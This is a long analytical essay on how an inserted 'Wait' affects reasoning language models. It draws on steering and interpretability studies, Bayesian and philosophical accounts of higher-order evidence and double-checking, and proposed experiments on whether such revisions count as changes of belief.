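Other researchers have looked for activity linked to reconsideration, whatever the answer. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token before a spontaneous "wait" with activations at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, where no reconsideration followed. The two groups were clearly separate in both a small distilled model and its base model. Adding the average difference between the groups to the activations raised accuracy by up to 12% on mathematics and science benchmarks. Subtracting it shortened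 outputs by more than 32% with little loss of accuracy.

Some of this activity starts well before the model writes "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations 8 to 13 tokens before a distilled Llama model backtracked, often near the start of the previous sentence. Steering the model along this direction made it backtrack more. The direction seems to represent something more abstract than the token "Wait", because steering didn't simply make that token more likely. They could compute the direction from the base model's activations alone, but steering with it made only the reasoning model backtrack. The direction is at most part of the mechanism, since it was often active when no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it.

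In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke the same reasoning model's activations down into 32,768 features and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next token. They then steered the model with the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most. Some of the suppressing features made the model return to the start of the problem, express uncertainty or conclude. Many of the promoting features just made it repeat "wait".

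More reconsideration didn't consistently lead to more correct answers. Without steering, the model solved 81 of 100 mathematics problems. It solved 79 to 84 when steered with one of three suppressing features, and 61 when steered with one promoting feature. Its outputs were 21% to 45% longer in all four cases.

These studies show that a typical spontaneous "wait" differs from an inserted one. The difference comes from the preceding text, since identical text produces the same activations whoever supplied the word. A model usually writes "wait" after text that has already put it in a state favourable to reconsidering, whereas forced continuation adds the word when the model is about to stop and that state may be weak or absent. We therefore can't infer what an inserted "Wait" does inside the model from steering results for spontaneous revisions.

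### After an inserted cue

The closest study of an inserted "Wait" measured the model's readiness to reconsider, not its current answer. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small non-reasoning models flawed solutions to school word problems, each ending with a cue. They compared the activations at cues that invite reconsideration with those at neutral symbols and at words that demand an answer. The table shows how often each kind of cue led to the right answer.

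| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Gemma3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" (average) | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| Neutral symbols (average) | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| "Wait" | 36.0 | 58.7 |
| "Alternatively" | 47.0 | 68.4 |

"Alternatively" did better than "Wait" here, the reverse of what Ringel and colleagues found in reasoning models. Adding the average difference between the activations for two kinds of cue generally moved accuracy in the expected direction, but it helped less than inserting the words. Suppressing reconsideration was easier than producing it. The researchers read the activations at the cue, so part of the measured difference must come from the cues being different words. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model's support for the wrong answer had weakened by the time the cue appeared.

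Repeated sampling can show how an instance's answers change, though without looking at activations. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, stopped traces from eight models at chosen points and let each continue several times. If *V*(*s*) is the share of continuations from state *s* that reach the right answer, and *V*_q(*s*) is the share after inserting a cue *q*, the effect of the cue is

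Δ*V*_q(*s*) = *V*_q(*s*) − *V*(*s*).

Researchers inserted phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into incorrect reasoning traces. When none of the sampled continuations from a point had succeeded, these phrases helped a little. Relevant information that didn't reveal the answer helped much more, and information from unrelated problems did little. The researchers also compared continuations with and without such words at about 13,400 points where the model had used them spontaneously. Reconsideration mostly helped where the model could already reach the right answer, and it made its answers less varied.

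A state may occasionally lead to the right answer even if none of its sampled continuations did. If the true success rate is 10%, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time. Some apparent gains in these states could therefore be due to chance, though the unrelated information provides a useful comparison.

Inserting "Wait" can greatly change how likely a model is to give a particular answer within a single trace. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a program repeatedly made a model answer, inserted "Wait" and sampled 20 new answers. For some problems, the number of correct answers rose from none to nearly all 20 within a few rounds, while for others it fell or stayed the same. These results don't show whether support for the old answer drops at the word itself or only after the model has written something new.

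### An experiment that would settle the timing

An experimenter could test this by saving a reasoning model's trace just before the end-of-thinking marker and continuing it several hundred times, half with "Wait," and half with the neutral "Next,". The questions would include some the model was about to get right and some it was about to get wrong.

At the cue and at fixed distances after it, the program would copy the trace and force an answer from the copy, leaving the original run to continue. Let *p*_Wait(*t*) be the share of these forced answers that match the earlier answer *t* tokens after "Wait,", and *p*_Next(*t*) the same share after "Next,". The difference between the words is

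*D*(*t*) = logit *p*_Wait(*t*) − logit *p*_Next(*t*),

with the logit defined as before. If 60% of forced answers match after "Wait," and 90% after "Next,", *D* is about −1.8. A clearly negative value at *t* = 0 would mean that the word had weakened the answer before the model wrote anything else. If *D* stayed near zero until the model wrote a new calculation, the change would more plausibly depend on that calculation.

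A probe would provide a second reading without interrupting the model. It should learn to predict the forced answer at each point, because a probe trained on the final answer might indicate a revision before it happened. It should read activations only from the cue onwards, since the cue can't change earlier ones.

Finally, in runs where the answer changed, the experimenter could restore the part of the activations that the probe reads to its value from before the cue. If this made the model return to its old answer, and an equally large change in a random direction did not, the internal change would have helped produce the revision.

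## Does an inserted "Wait" give the model a reason to doubt its answer?

An inserted "Wait" gives a model no good reason to doubt its answer, because the program inserts the word whether the answer is right or wrong. A reader who doesn't know about the program could still take the word as a sign of a mistake, since models write "Wait" more often after mistakes than after correct steps. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sign should lower a reasoner's confidence or only prompt a check. Measuring a model's confidence right after the word, before it rechecks anything, would help show which effect the word has on the model.

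### A sign that states nothing

The "Wait" in the raspberry example contained no claim about the spelling or the count. Some longer cues do contain a claim. For example, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried one that includes the words "something is not right".

But a sign of a mistake doesn't have to state anything. If a colleague who usually goes quiet on reaching a mistake goes quiet halfway down a page of your proof, the silence is a reason to look again. "Wait" could work the same way for someone reading a reasoning trace.

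How strong the sign is depends on how much more often the word follows mistakes. In the planted-error test by Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of wrong steps and 25.4% of correct ones once it had been through reinforcement learning. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, about 2.9. By Bayes's rule,

odds of a mistake after "Wait" = odds before × likelihood ratio.

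Suppose, for illustration, that the reader starts with a 0.30 chance that the last step is wrong. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and multiplying them by 2.9 gives 1.24, a probability of about 0.55. In a thousand such steps, "wait" would follow 221 of the 300 wrong ones and 178 of the 700 correct ones, so 221 of the 399 "waits" would come after a mistake.

The table shows that the ratio differs between models and between stages of training. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the table instead gives a measure from Hwang and colleagues, the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph in traces that end with a wrong answer and in traces that end with a right one.

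| Source of the word | Rate with a mistake (%) | Rate without one (%) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a mistake, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-3 before it | 47.1 | 19.9 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.8 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| A program that always inserts it | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.30 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to treat "wait" as a sign of doubt has to measure how strongly it indicates doubt in the specific model version.

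Applying the ratio of 2.9 again for each new "Wait", which would give 0.78 after two and 0.91 after three, wrongly treats each one as independent evidence. This would be a mistake even if the model had written all three itself, because models often write the word in chains such as "Wait, wait", where the second word adds little to the first. These chains became more common in OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning.

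### What the program does to the sign

The last row of the table describes forced continuation. "Wait" is equally likely to appear after right and wrong answers, so the chance of a mistake stays at 0.30 however many times the program repeats the word.

The naive reader, who uses the model's usual rates, may end up even further off than the jump from 0.30 to 0.55 suggests. The program inserts "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so the model has not just written the word on its own. At OLMo-3's rates, the absence of the word has a likelihood ratio of 0.263/0.746, or 0.35, which lowers the chance of a mistake from 0.30 to 0.13. The insertion therefore replaces mild evidence against a mistake with evidence for one. The rates come from steps in the middle of a solution, so the figures for the end of a trace would differ.

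A better-informed reader would allow for the program. If it inserts the word on a share *λ* of occasions and the model follows its usual habits on the rest, the likelihood ratio is

[*λ* + (1 − *λ*) × 0.737] / [*λ* + (1 − *λ*) × 0.254].

With *λ* at one half, the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the chance of a mistake rises only to 0.37.

All this describes an imaginary reader, and none of the experiments shows that a language model calculates a chance of error when it processes "Wait". But the naive reader, like the model, can't tell from the word itself who put it there.

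### Models respond to uninformative doubt

Models respond to inserted expressions of doubt that carry no information. In *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026), nine open-weight models reasoned about a question and then either answered it or called a tool for help. Just before the end of the reasoning, a program inserted "I feel confident in my answer." in one run and "I do not feel confident in my answer." in another. The preceding text was identical in both runs, and the model could continue reasoning before it decided.

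The models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt in all 18 combinations of model and task. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, but the difference was between 53 and 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. A reader who knew the program chose the sentences regardless of the answers would have ignored both sentences.

Saxena and Upadhyay also checked whether the changes suited each model's abilities. They counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to calling the tool for a question it had failed unaided, or to answering without the tool a question it had got right unaided. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points more than random selection would give. If the sentences had worked mainly by making models re-check their reasoning and find real mistakes, the changes should have been more clearly concentrated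 on questions the models couldn't answer.

This suggests that expressed doubt can influence a decision even when the model finds nothing wrong. But the inserted sentence is an explicit statement of low confidence, unlike "Wait", and asking for help is different from changing an answer. The models may also have re-checked their reasoning and failed to find their mistakes.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

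Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how well someone has reasoned, as opposed to first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a medical resident who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep suggests that he may have misjudged the symptoms, even though it has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, so he lowers his confidence until he can carefully re-check his thinking.

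If "Wait" is evidence of anything, it is evidence of this kind, because it could indicate a counting mistake but gives no information about the letters themselves. An inserted "Wait" resembles a variation on Christensen's example in which the nurse tells every resident that they have been awake for 36 hours, without looking at the rota. A resident who trusts the nurse has a reason to worry, unless they know about this habit.

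Christensen argues that misleading evidence is still evidence. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't rationally ignore strong but misleading evidence that they had taken a mind-altering drug. On this view, an inserted "Wait" could be misleading evidence for a reader who had good grounds to associate the word with mistakes and no reason to suspect that a program had inserted it. The reader would then have reason to doubt the answer even if it was right, and if it was wrong, the doubt would be correct only by luck.

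The evidence would also not support any particular alternative answer. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. The disagreement gives each of them a reason to doubt their own figure and some reason to believe the other's. "Wait" is more like the drug, because it names no alternative. A reader could take it as a reason to doubt that "raspberry" has two r's, but not as a reason to think that it has three. "Wait" may trigger the revision, but any support for three has to come from what the model writes next.

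The force of higher-order evidence also depends on whose reasoning it concerns. If someone has drugged your coffee, you have a reason to doubt your answer to a logic puzzle, but a friend who drank nothing and reached the same answer does not. Similarly, an experimenter who knows how the program works has no reason to doubt the answer because of the "Wait", even when reading the same trace as the naive reader.

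### Lower confidence or only a check?

Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, uses a lunch bill to illustrate the main positions. Claire correctly works out that she owes $25, but her friend Mallory gets $27. Conciliationists think Claire should become less confident. Defenders of a steadfast view think she should keep her answer because she reasoned correctly. On a third view, level-splitting, she should keep believing that she owes $25 while also believing that this belief is unjustified.

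The case for lowering confidence is strongest when the stakes are high. The entry *Higher-Order Evidence* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her thinking. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time, so it would be reckless to fly on. She can't argue that her calculation was correct and so her mind must be clear, because that argument relies on the reasoning in doubt. Many philosophers therefore think she has to set that reasoning aside. This would be difficult for a model that continues after "Wait", because its earlier reasoning stays in the text it continues from.

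Critics point out that the pilot's gauges support her conclusion just as well as before. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that letting higher-order evidence defeat a belief requires a two-tiered theory of justification, and that this leads to a puzzle. Suppose one rule tells the pilot to believe what her evidence supports, and a second makes an exception when she may be impaired. She could then get evidence that she is misapplying the second rule, which would call for a third. Either the rules never end, or some rule is immune to such doubts. If one rule can be immune, it is unclear why the first rule couldn't have been.

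Other philosophers think the first response should be to check. Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, argues that someone who receives strong higher-order evidence ought to double-check, and so may not treat the question as settled. Since being permitted to keep a belief would also permit them to treat the question as settled, they may not simply keep the belief until they have checked. Staffel similarly thinks that Claire's conclusion becomes provisional again until she has redone the sum. How far her confidence should fall in the meantime depends on which parts of her reasoning are in doubt.

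Checking doesn't always require doubt, though. Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can rationally double-check things they already know, for example to become more certain. A check can also be worthwhile because there was already a risk of error. An hourly timer that reminds a pilot to look at the fuel gauge gives no evidence about the fuel, but looking may still be sensible. This seems to be the best argument for inserting "Wait". With a 0.30 chance of a mistake, the model already had a reason to check, and the word can prompt it to do so without being evidence of a mistake.

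Repeating "Wait" gives the model less reason to doubt its answer. Palmira imagines a diner who hears from fifty independent, trustworthy sources that a pill has impaired her arithmetic. Each time she re-checks the bill and gets the same result, she gains evidence that her reasoning is reliable, until a further warning is too weak to require another check. The "Waits" a program inserts give even less reason to check, because they aren't independent warnings. Some of the model's responses to them also aren't real checks. *Checking Again* distinguishes people who are trying to collect more information from those who jiggle a lock out of habit, and a model that repeats its previous solution word for word is closer to the second group.

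If the re-checks keep giving different answers, the changes become a reason for doubt. Palmira discusses a history enthusiast who changes her mind every day about how Amelia Earhart died, without new evidence, and so learns that her judgement on the subject is unreliable. When the s1 model switched back and forth between two answers to a single AIME problem, its users had a similar reason to distrust both.

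### How to tell doubt from a check

The two possibilities predict different patterns of confidence. If the model treats "Wait" as a sign of error, its confidence should fall immediately, whether its answer is right or wrong. For the naive reader, the size of the fall follows from Bayes's rule. If *p* is the confidence in the earlier answer before the word and *p*′ the confidence after it, then

logit *p*′ = logit *p* − ln 2.9 ≈ logit *p* − 1.07.

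Confidence of 0.70 would fall to 0.45, and confidence of 0.95 to 0.87. In the experiment proposed earlier, which compares forced answers after "Wait," and "Next,", the difference *D* would be about −1.07 at *t* = 0 for every question. This assumes that "Next," is neutral and that the shares of forced answers reflect the model's confidence.

If "Wait" only prompts a check, *D* should start at zero. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.70, and the check detects 60% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones. Confidence would rise to 0.85 if the answer passed and fall to 0.16 if it failed. The average over all checks would still be 0.70, so a check can be worth making even if nothing has lowered confidence first.

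The naive reader would remain more doubtful even after the same successful check, which would raise its confidence from 0.45 to only 0.66. This suggests a second test, which avoids forcing an answer straight after "Wait,", where the text would be unusual. An experimenter could write the same successful recount after "Wait," in some runs and after "Next," in others before forcing an answer. If the original answer had less support in the "Wait," runs, that would show that the word had an effect that the recount didn't remove.

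"Wait" might simply make a different number a more likely continuation, so even an immediate fall in confidence wouldn't prove that the model took the word as evidence. To test this, the experimenter could state in the prompt that a program inserts "Wait" after every answer, right or wrong. A model that used the word as evidence, and understood the notice, should then lose little or no confidence. If confidence still fell as far as before, the fall would look more like a habit of continuing text than a judgement about the answer.

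## Can a revision set off by a program be a change of belief?

If a model can have beliefs at all, a revision set off by a program can be a change of belief, provided the new answer rests on something the model worked out after the "Wait" and not only on the word itself. People also change their minds after prompts that give them no evidence, so the fact that a program inserted the word doesn't rule out a real change. But some revisions have no visible basis, and a model might write convincing reasoning to fit an answer that had already changed.

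### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows.

1. A change of belief has to be a response to reasons.
2. An inserted "Wait" is not a reason.
3. The revision happens because of the inserted "Wait".
4. So the revision is not a change of belief.

This argument is separate from the question of whether an answer in a trace can be a belief. The sceptic holds that even if the model did believe "raspberry" has two r's, on whichever account of belief the reader prefers, switching to three wouldn't be a change of belief, because a line of code produced the switch.

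### Do beliefs change only for reasons?

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. These are still beliefs, even though the lesion is only a reason why she has them and not her reason for having them.

Hieronymi (2004, *Controlling Attitudes*) discusses a stranger example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The Credamites, an imaginary people, can make themselves believe something because the belief would be good to have. They then forget how they came to believe it and regard it as true. Hieronymi accepts that they end up with real beliefs. A belief can therefore be real despite an odd origin, at least if its holder doesn't know about that origin. A model is in a similar position, because nothing in the text shows that a program inserted the "Wait".

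The sceptic can instead adopt a narrower premise, that *changing one's mind* has to be a response to reasons, whereas Jessie's beliefs merely change. Hieronymi's account of belief helps to explain the difference. To believe something, on this view, is to be committed to its truth, so others can ask why you think so and point out inconsistencies. We control our beliefs by answering questions about what is true, which Hieronymi calls evaluative control. For example, someone who expects a 45-minute drive to the airport, and then learns that they must leave at rush hour, works out the time again and so forms a new belief.

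We control cars and coffee cups differently, by acting on them to suit our purposes. Hieronymi calls this managerial control. We can manage beliefs too, but only indirectly. If your life depended on testifying convincingly that the butler was innocent, you might conclude that it would be good to believe it. But that conclusion would be about the value of the belief, and you could still think the butler did it.

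In these terms, the sceptic's claim is that the program manages the model's answer and the model evaluates nothing.

### Trigger and basis

The sceptic can keep premise 2, at least for the bare word "Wait", because the word is no evidence of a mistake when a program inserts it after every answer. But a model that revises after reading a longer cue, such as "There is a mistake", may be responding to testimony.

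Premise 3 is also true in one sense, since the model would have stopped at two without the insertion. But "because of" can refer either to the trigger, which started the reconsideration, or to the basis, which supports the resulting answer. The argument works only if a revision whose trigger is not a reason can't have a reason as its basis.

Hieronymi's example of a sleepless person shows why this assumption is wrong. In it, you can't sleep because you are worried whether your friends got home safely through a storm. Wanting to sleep gives you a reason to phone them, but it is no evidence that they are safe. If they answer from home, their answer is the evidence your new belief rests on. Hieronymi describes this as a division of labour in which the usefulness of a belief can support an investigation, but only the investigation's findings can support its conclusion.

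In the raspberry case, the inserted "Wait" explains why the model counted again. The letters it then listed may explain why it answered three. If it had already written three, the program would have inserted the same word, and an accurate recount would have confirmed the answer. So the word alone doesn't explain why the answer changed to three.

One party can also have managerial control while another has evaluative control. Hieronymi remarks that we can manage other people's beliefs quite effectively. A teacher who tells a pupil to redo a sum does this in a small way, but the pupil still has to do the sum. Likewise, an experimenter who inserts "Wait" may manage the process while the model does whatever evaluating takes place.

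### Reopening a settled question

The sceptic might accept that the recount supports the answer three but object to an earlier step. The model had to stop treating its old answer as settled before it could adopt a new one. If that happened at the word "Wait", before the model had counted anything, the model gave up a belief for no reason.

Jane Friedman's account of double-checking in *Checking Again* makes this objection more precise. Someone who double-checks the stove starts out believing it is off. They reopen the question, suspend judgement while they look, and settle on an answer again. So a check that ends in a different answer involves two changes, from belief to suspended judgement and from suspended judgement to a new belief.

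Friedman argues that the first of these changes doesn't need new evidence. Surgeons who know which arm to amputate should still check the chart, even though nothing has made their belief less likely to be true. Under what Friedman calls the Overlap Thesis, the same evidence can justify either believing something or suspending judgement about it. If that is right, a model could be justified in reopening its count after a meaningless prompt.

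The permission has limits. Friedman thinks your evidence can be too good to justify suspending judgement, as when you wonder where your mother is while having lunch with her. Someone who keeps checking the stove in new ways eventually reaches that point, even though each check adds evidence. A model that had confirmed its count by several sound methods would be in a similar position at the next "Wait". Reopening the question would then be unreasonable, but the model could still change its mind as a result.

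Other philosophers describe double-checking as something you can do while still holding the belief. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, argues that to double-check something you know is to make sure that you know it. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, suggests that inquirers may deliberately set some knowledge aside, which can make it reasonable to inquire into what they already know. On a view like this, the model could go on believing that there are two r's until the recount contradicted it, so the sceptic's objection to the earlier step would not apply.

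### When people have to guess again

Psychologists have often asked people to reconsider answers without telling them anything new. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had people answer eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for a group that made the second guess three weeks later.

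These second guesses aren't good evidence of changed beliefs, because the instructions required a different answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, ran a more useful comparison. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Half of the students later dated the events again, without seeing their first estimates or having to change them. The other half saw their first estimates and were told to assume that each was "off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

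| | Estimated again | Assumed an error first |
|---|---|---|
| Second estimate identical to the first (%) | 20.2 | 0.7 |
| Estimates on opposite sides of the true date (%) | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| Reduction in error from averaging the two (%) | 0.3 | 4.1 |

For comparison, averaging a student's estimate with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%. The second estimates on their own were hardly better than the first: they were closer to the true date by 0.4 years in the group that simply estimated again and by 4.5 years in the other group, and the larger improvement was not statistically reliable. Most of the benefit came from averaging, but a model that revises its answer after "Wait" normally replaces the old answer rather than averaging the two.

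Researchers disagree about whether the instructions helped. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, calculated the rates of identical answers in the table and pointed out that the original measure counts an unchanged answer as zero improvement. They instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is a psychological fact, so a measure shouldn't exclude the effect of overcoming it. They accepted that the instructions' advantage depends on the measure.

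The instructions still clearly separate what triggers a revision from what it is based on. The students had to assume they had made an error whether or not they had, so the assumption was not evidence of one. Any support for a new date had to come from what they then remembered or worked out. If a student remembered that an invention came after a certain war and changed its date to fit, we would normally say the student had changed their mind.

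"Consider the opposite" instructions, on which this procedure was based, have a similar structure. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people assess new evidence on social issues and test impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This held whether the prompt was an explicit instruction or material that made the opposite possibility more obvious. A prompt may therefore work by bringing neglected considerations to mind, which a general demand for fairness doesn't do.

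These studies are evidence against the idea that a revision prompted from outside can't be a change of mind. They can't show that language models change their minds, because the subjects were students, and we already had other reasons to think the students had beliefs.

The sceptic can also cite them, since a second guess can improve on the first without any reason for the change. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, imagine Sally, who has to estimate what percentage of people prefer psychology to economics. The true figure is 55%, and her guesses vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she first says 62% and then draws again from the same distribution, her second guess will be below 62% about three times in four. Her guess will usually move in the right direction, even though she has found no fault in the first one and her underlying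 opinion hasn't changed.

A corrected answer therefore doesn't prove that a person or a model revised it by reasoning. Thinking explicitly about the error doesn't always help either. In nine studies with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons found that asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme in the same direction. As a result, averaging the two guesses helped less on most questions, and helped more only on questions with extreme answers.

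### The sceptic's rejoinders

An inserted "Wait" appears in the model's reasoning as if the model had written it, so inserting it is closer to planting a thought in someone's head than to asking them to think again. A student told to think again knows that the instruction comes from someone else and can ignore it.

When a program inserts "Wait", it starts the reconsideration, but that matters less for what the result is based on, because human doubts can also start for no identifiable reason. You may suddenly wonder whether you locked the door, and then find it open. Your belief that it is open is based on what you saw. The objection would be much stronger if the program had also written the check, because it would then have planted the finding too. When the program inserts only "Wait", the model still generates the check, which can confirm the old answer.

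Another objection is that a model's answer can oscillate without any new finding, as the s1 model's answer to one AIME problem did. If the model moves from one answer to another and back on the same information, it is hard to see a reason for either change. Random redrawing, as in Sally's case, would explain the pattern better. This is a good objection to those revisions, but not to one that identifies a mistake and then survives further checks.

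The most serious objection is that the recount may be a rationalisation. Perhaps "Wait" immediately makes a different number more likely, and the model then writes a check that leads to it. The trace would look the same as if the model had counted first and then changed its answer, so the defender needs evidence about what caused the new answer.

### Why the kind of cause matters

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses require the reason to cause the belief. A person may have a good reason for a belief but hold it because of a prejudice, in which case the belief is not based on the good reason.

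Causing the belief isn't enough either. Donald Davidson described a similar problem for actions. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and knowledge caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

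In an example from Alvin Plantinga, you suddenly see Sylvia, become rattled and spill hot tea on your leg. You then believe that your leg hurts. Your belief that you saw Sylvia helped to cause your belief about your leg, but isn't your evidence for it.

A recount could also produce a model's new answer in a deviant way. Suppose the model numbers the letters of "raspberry" and so writes "3. s". If that numeral makes the model more likely to answer 3, the recount has caused the right answer without the number of r's playing any part. This would look like a successful check to someone who saw only the trace.

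Kevin McCain's account of basing suggests a test for the right kind of cause. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each is a direct cause of it, and if together they would be enough to produce the belief without its other direct causes. The test excludes seeing Sylvia in the tea example, because that affects the belief about your leg only through the accident and the pain. It doesn't automatically exclude "Wait", because the inserted word stays in the trace and can still influence the final answer directly, however much reasoning comes in between.

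An experimenter could therefore vary the word and the recount separately. They would start with a trace in which the model has listed the letters after "Wait," but hasn't yet given a new total. They would replace "Wait," with "Next," in some copies and remove one r from the list in some copies. Then they would have the model finish each version many times and count how often it answers three. The percentages below are invented to show what two opposite explanations would predict.

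| Text before the new total | Answers of three if the recount is the basis (%) | Answers of three if the word does the work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait," with three r's listed | 95 | 90 |
| "Next," with three r's listed | 93 | 12 |
| "Wait," with two r's listed | 5 | 88 |
| "Next," with two r's listed | 4 | 10 |

The experimenter could rule out the influence of the numeral by removing the numbering and repeating the test with other words and counts. If the answer follows the number of listed letters throughout, the model has a general disposition to answer by counting. John Turri's account of basing requires something like this disposition. For a belief to be based on a reason, the reason must cause it in a way that manifests one of the believer's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. Blake-Turner, in a guide to the literature on acting and believing for reasons,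 notes that causal theorists increasingly appeal to dispositions to deal with deviant causal chains.

On Ru Ye's account, the believer must also believe that the reason supports the conclusion, and this further belief must be what makes the reason effective. Showing that a model answers by counting wouldn't show that it believes the count supports its answer, so a defender who accepts this account has more to prove.

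Accounts of basing differ most when the word and the recount would each be enough on its own. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose faith in tarot-like cards convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is sound. The crime is so horrible that the argument alone couldn't overcome his wish to see the client guilty, so only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone cause the lawyer's belief.

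Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's verdict by also counting reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual causes had been absent. On this approach, an answer of three could rest on the recount even if "Wait" produced it first, as long as the recount would have produced it without "Wait". Goldman's view does not allow this. The results with "Next," would show whether the recount was sufficient, but the experimenter would also have to find out which cause was active in the original run.

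The editing test has another gap, because even if the final answer depends on the recount, the model may already have been biased towards a different answer when it wrote the recount. To look for this bias, an experimenter could use words that the model had counted correctly and compare recounts after "Wait," and "Next,". If the model miscounted more often after "Wait,", and the miscounts led to new answers, pressure towards a different answer would plausibly be distorting the recounts.

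### Three traces compared

Suppose a model is asked how many r's are in "raspberry", and in three separate traces it answers two before the program inserts "Wait". In the first, the model then lists the letters, notes that it had counted the double r as a single letter, and answers three. In the second, it writes "that doesn't seem right, the answer is three" and stops. In the third, it writes "let me check that" and repeats that there are two.

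| After "Wait" | The sceptic's conclusion | The defender's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the double r and answers three | Possibly a rationalisation of a switch that the word caused | A reasoned change of belief, if the answer depends on the finding |
| The model answers three and gives no finding | A mechanical change of output | No evidence of a reasoned change, though a belief may have changed |
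| The model repeats two | No change of belief, and perhaps no real check | No change of belief, though the model may have checked and failed to find the mistake |

The defender's best case is the one where the model finds the double r, because this explains both why the old answer was wrong and why the new one is right. If removing an r from the list brings back the answer two, and replacing "Wait," with "Next," makes little difference, the sceptic has no good reason left to call the change mechanical. The sceptic could still deny that either answer was a belief, but that would take a different argument.

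The dispositional account of basing gives a further test. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes this account as holding, roughly, that a belief rests on a reason when the person would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. An experimenter could tell the model that the spelling it had used contained a typing error and give it a corrected one with one fewer r. If the model had relied on the letters, it should lower its count.

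For a revision to count as a change of belief, the model's reason for it doesn't have to be good. The medical model described earlier dropped a correct answer about a girl's kidneys after recalling false anatomy. If the false recollection produced the new answer, the model had a reason for the revision, although a bad one. People also change their minds for bad reasons, so the loss of a correct answer isn't evidence against a change of belief.

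The switch without a finding is harder to defend as a change of belief, even though three is correct. Nothing in the text supports the switch, and a random redraw could have produced it. The defender might reply that the model recounted internally and wrote down only the result, as a person can do with a short word. That is possible, but showing it would take evidence from the model's activations or from how its answers vary with the spelling. Without that evidence, the defender can say only that the model may have acquired a new belief in the way Jessie did.

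The repeated answer shows that "Wait" doesn't force a revision, which helps the defender a little. But "let me check that" is weak evidence that the model checked anything. If the model copied its earlier sentence, it probably didn't reopen the question in Friedman's sense. If it listed the letters and again missed the double r, it did try to check, and it now has an additional, faulty reason for its answer. Causal theories can allow for this, because a reason may sustain a belief that something else produced. Reconsideration can therefore change the model's reasons for an answer without changing the answer.

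### Never believed, or only weakly held?

The old answer could have been a belief even though one word was enough to dislodge it. The sceptic may deny this, even if the new answer has a good basis, but how a state ends doesn't determine what it was. If a pill could erase your belief that Paris is in France, you would still have believed it before you took the pill.

Easy revision doesn't show that the belief was weak, because the new evidence may have been strong. Suppose the model was 95% confident that a word has two r's, with three as the only alternative, so the odds for two were 19 to 1. Suppose a recount is 100 times as likely to show three r's if there are three as it is if there are two. After a recount that shows three, the odds for two are 19 to 100, and the model's confidence in two should be about 16%. A person who was sure of the answer could change their mind just as quickly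 on seeing the letters.

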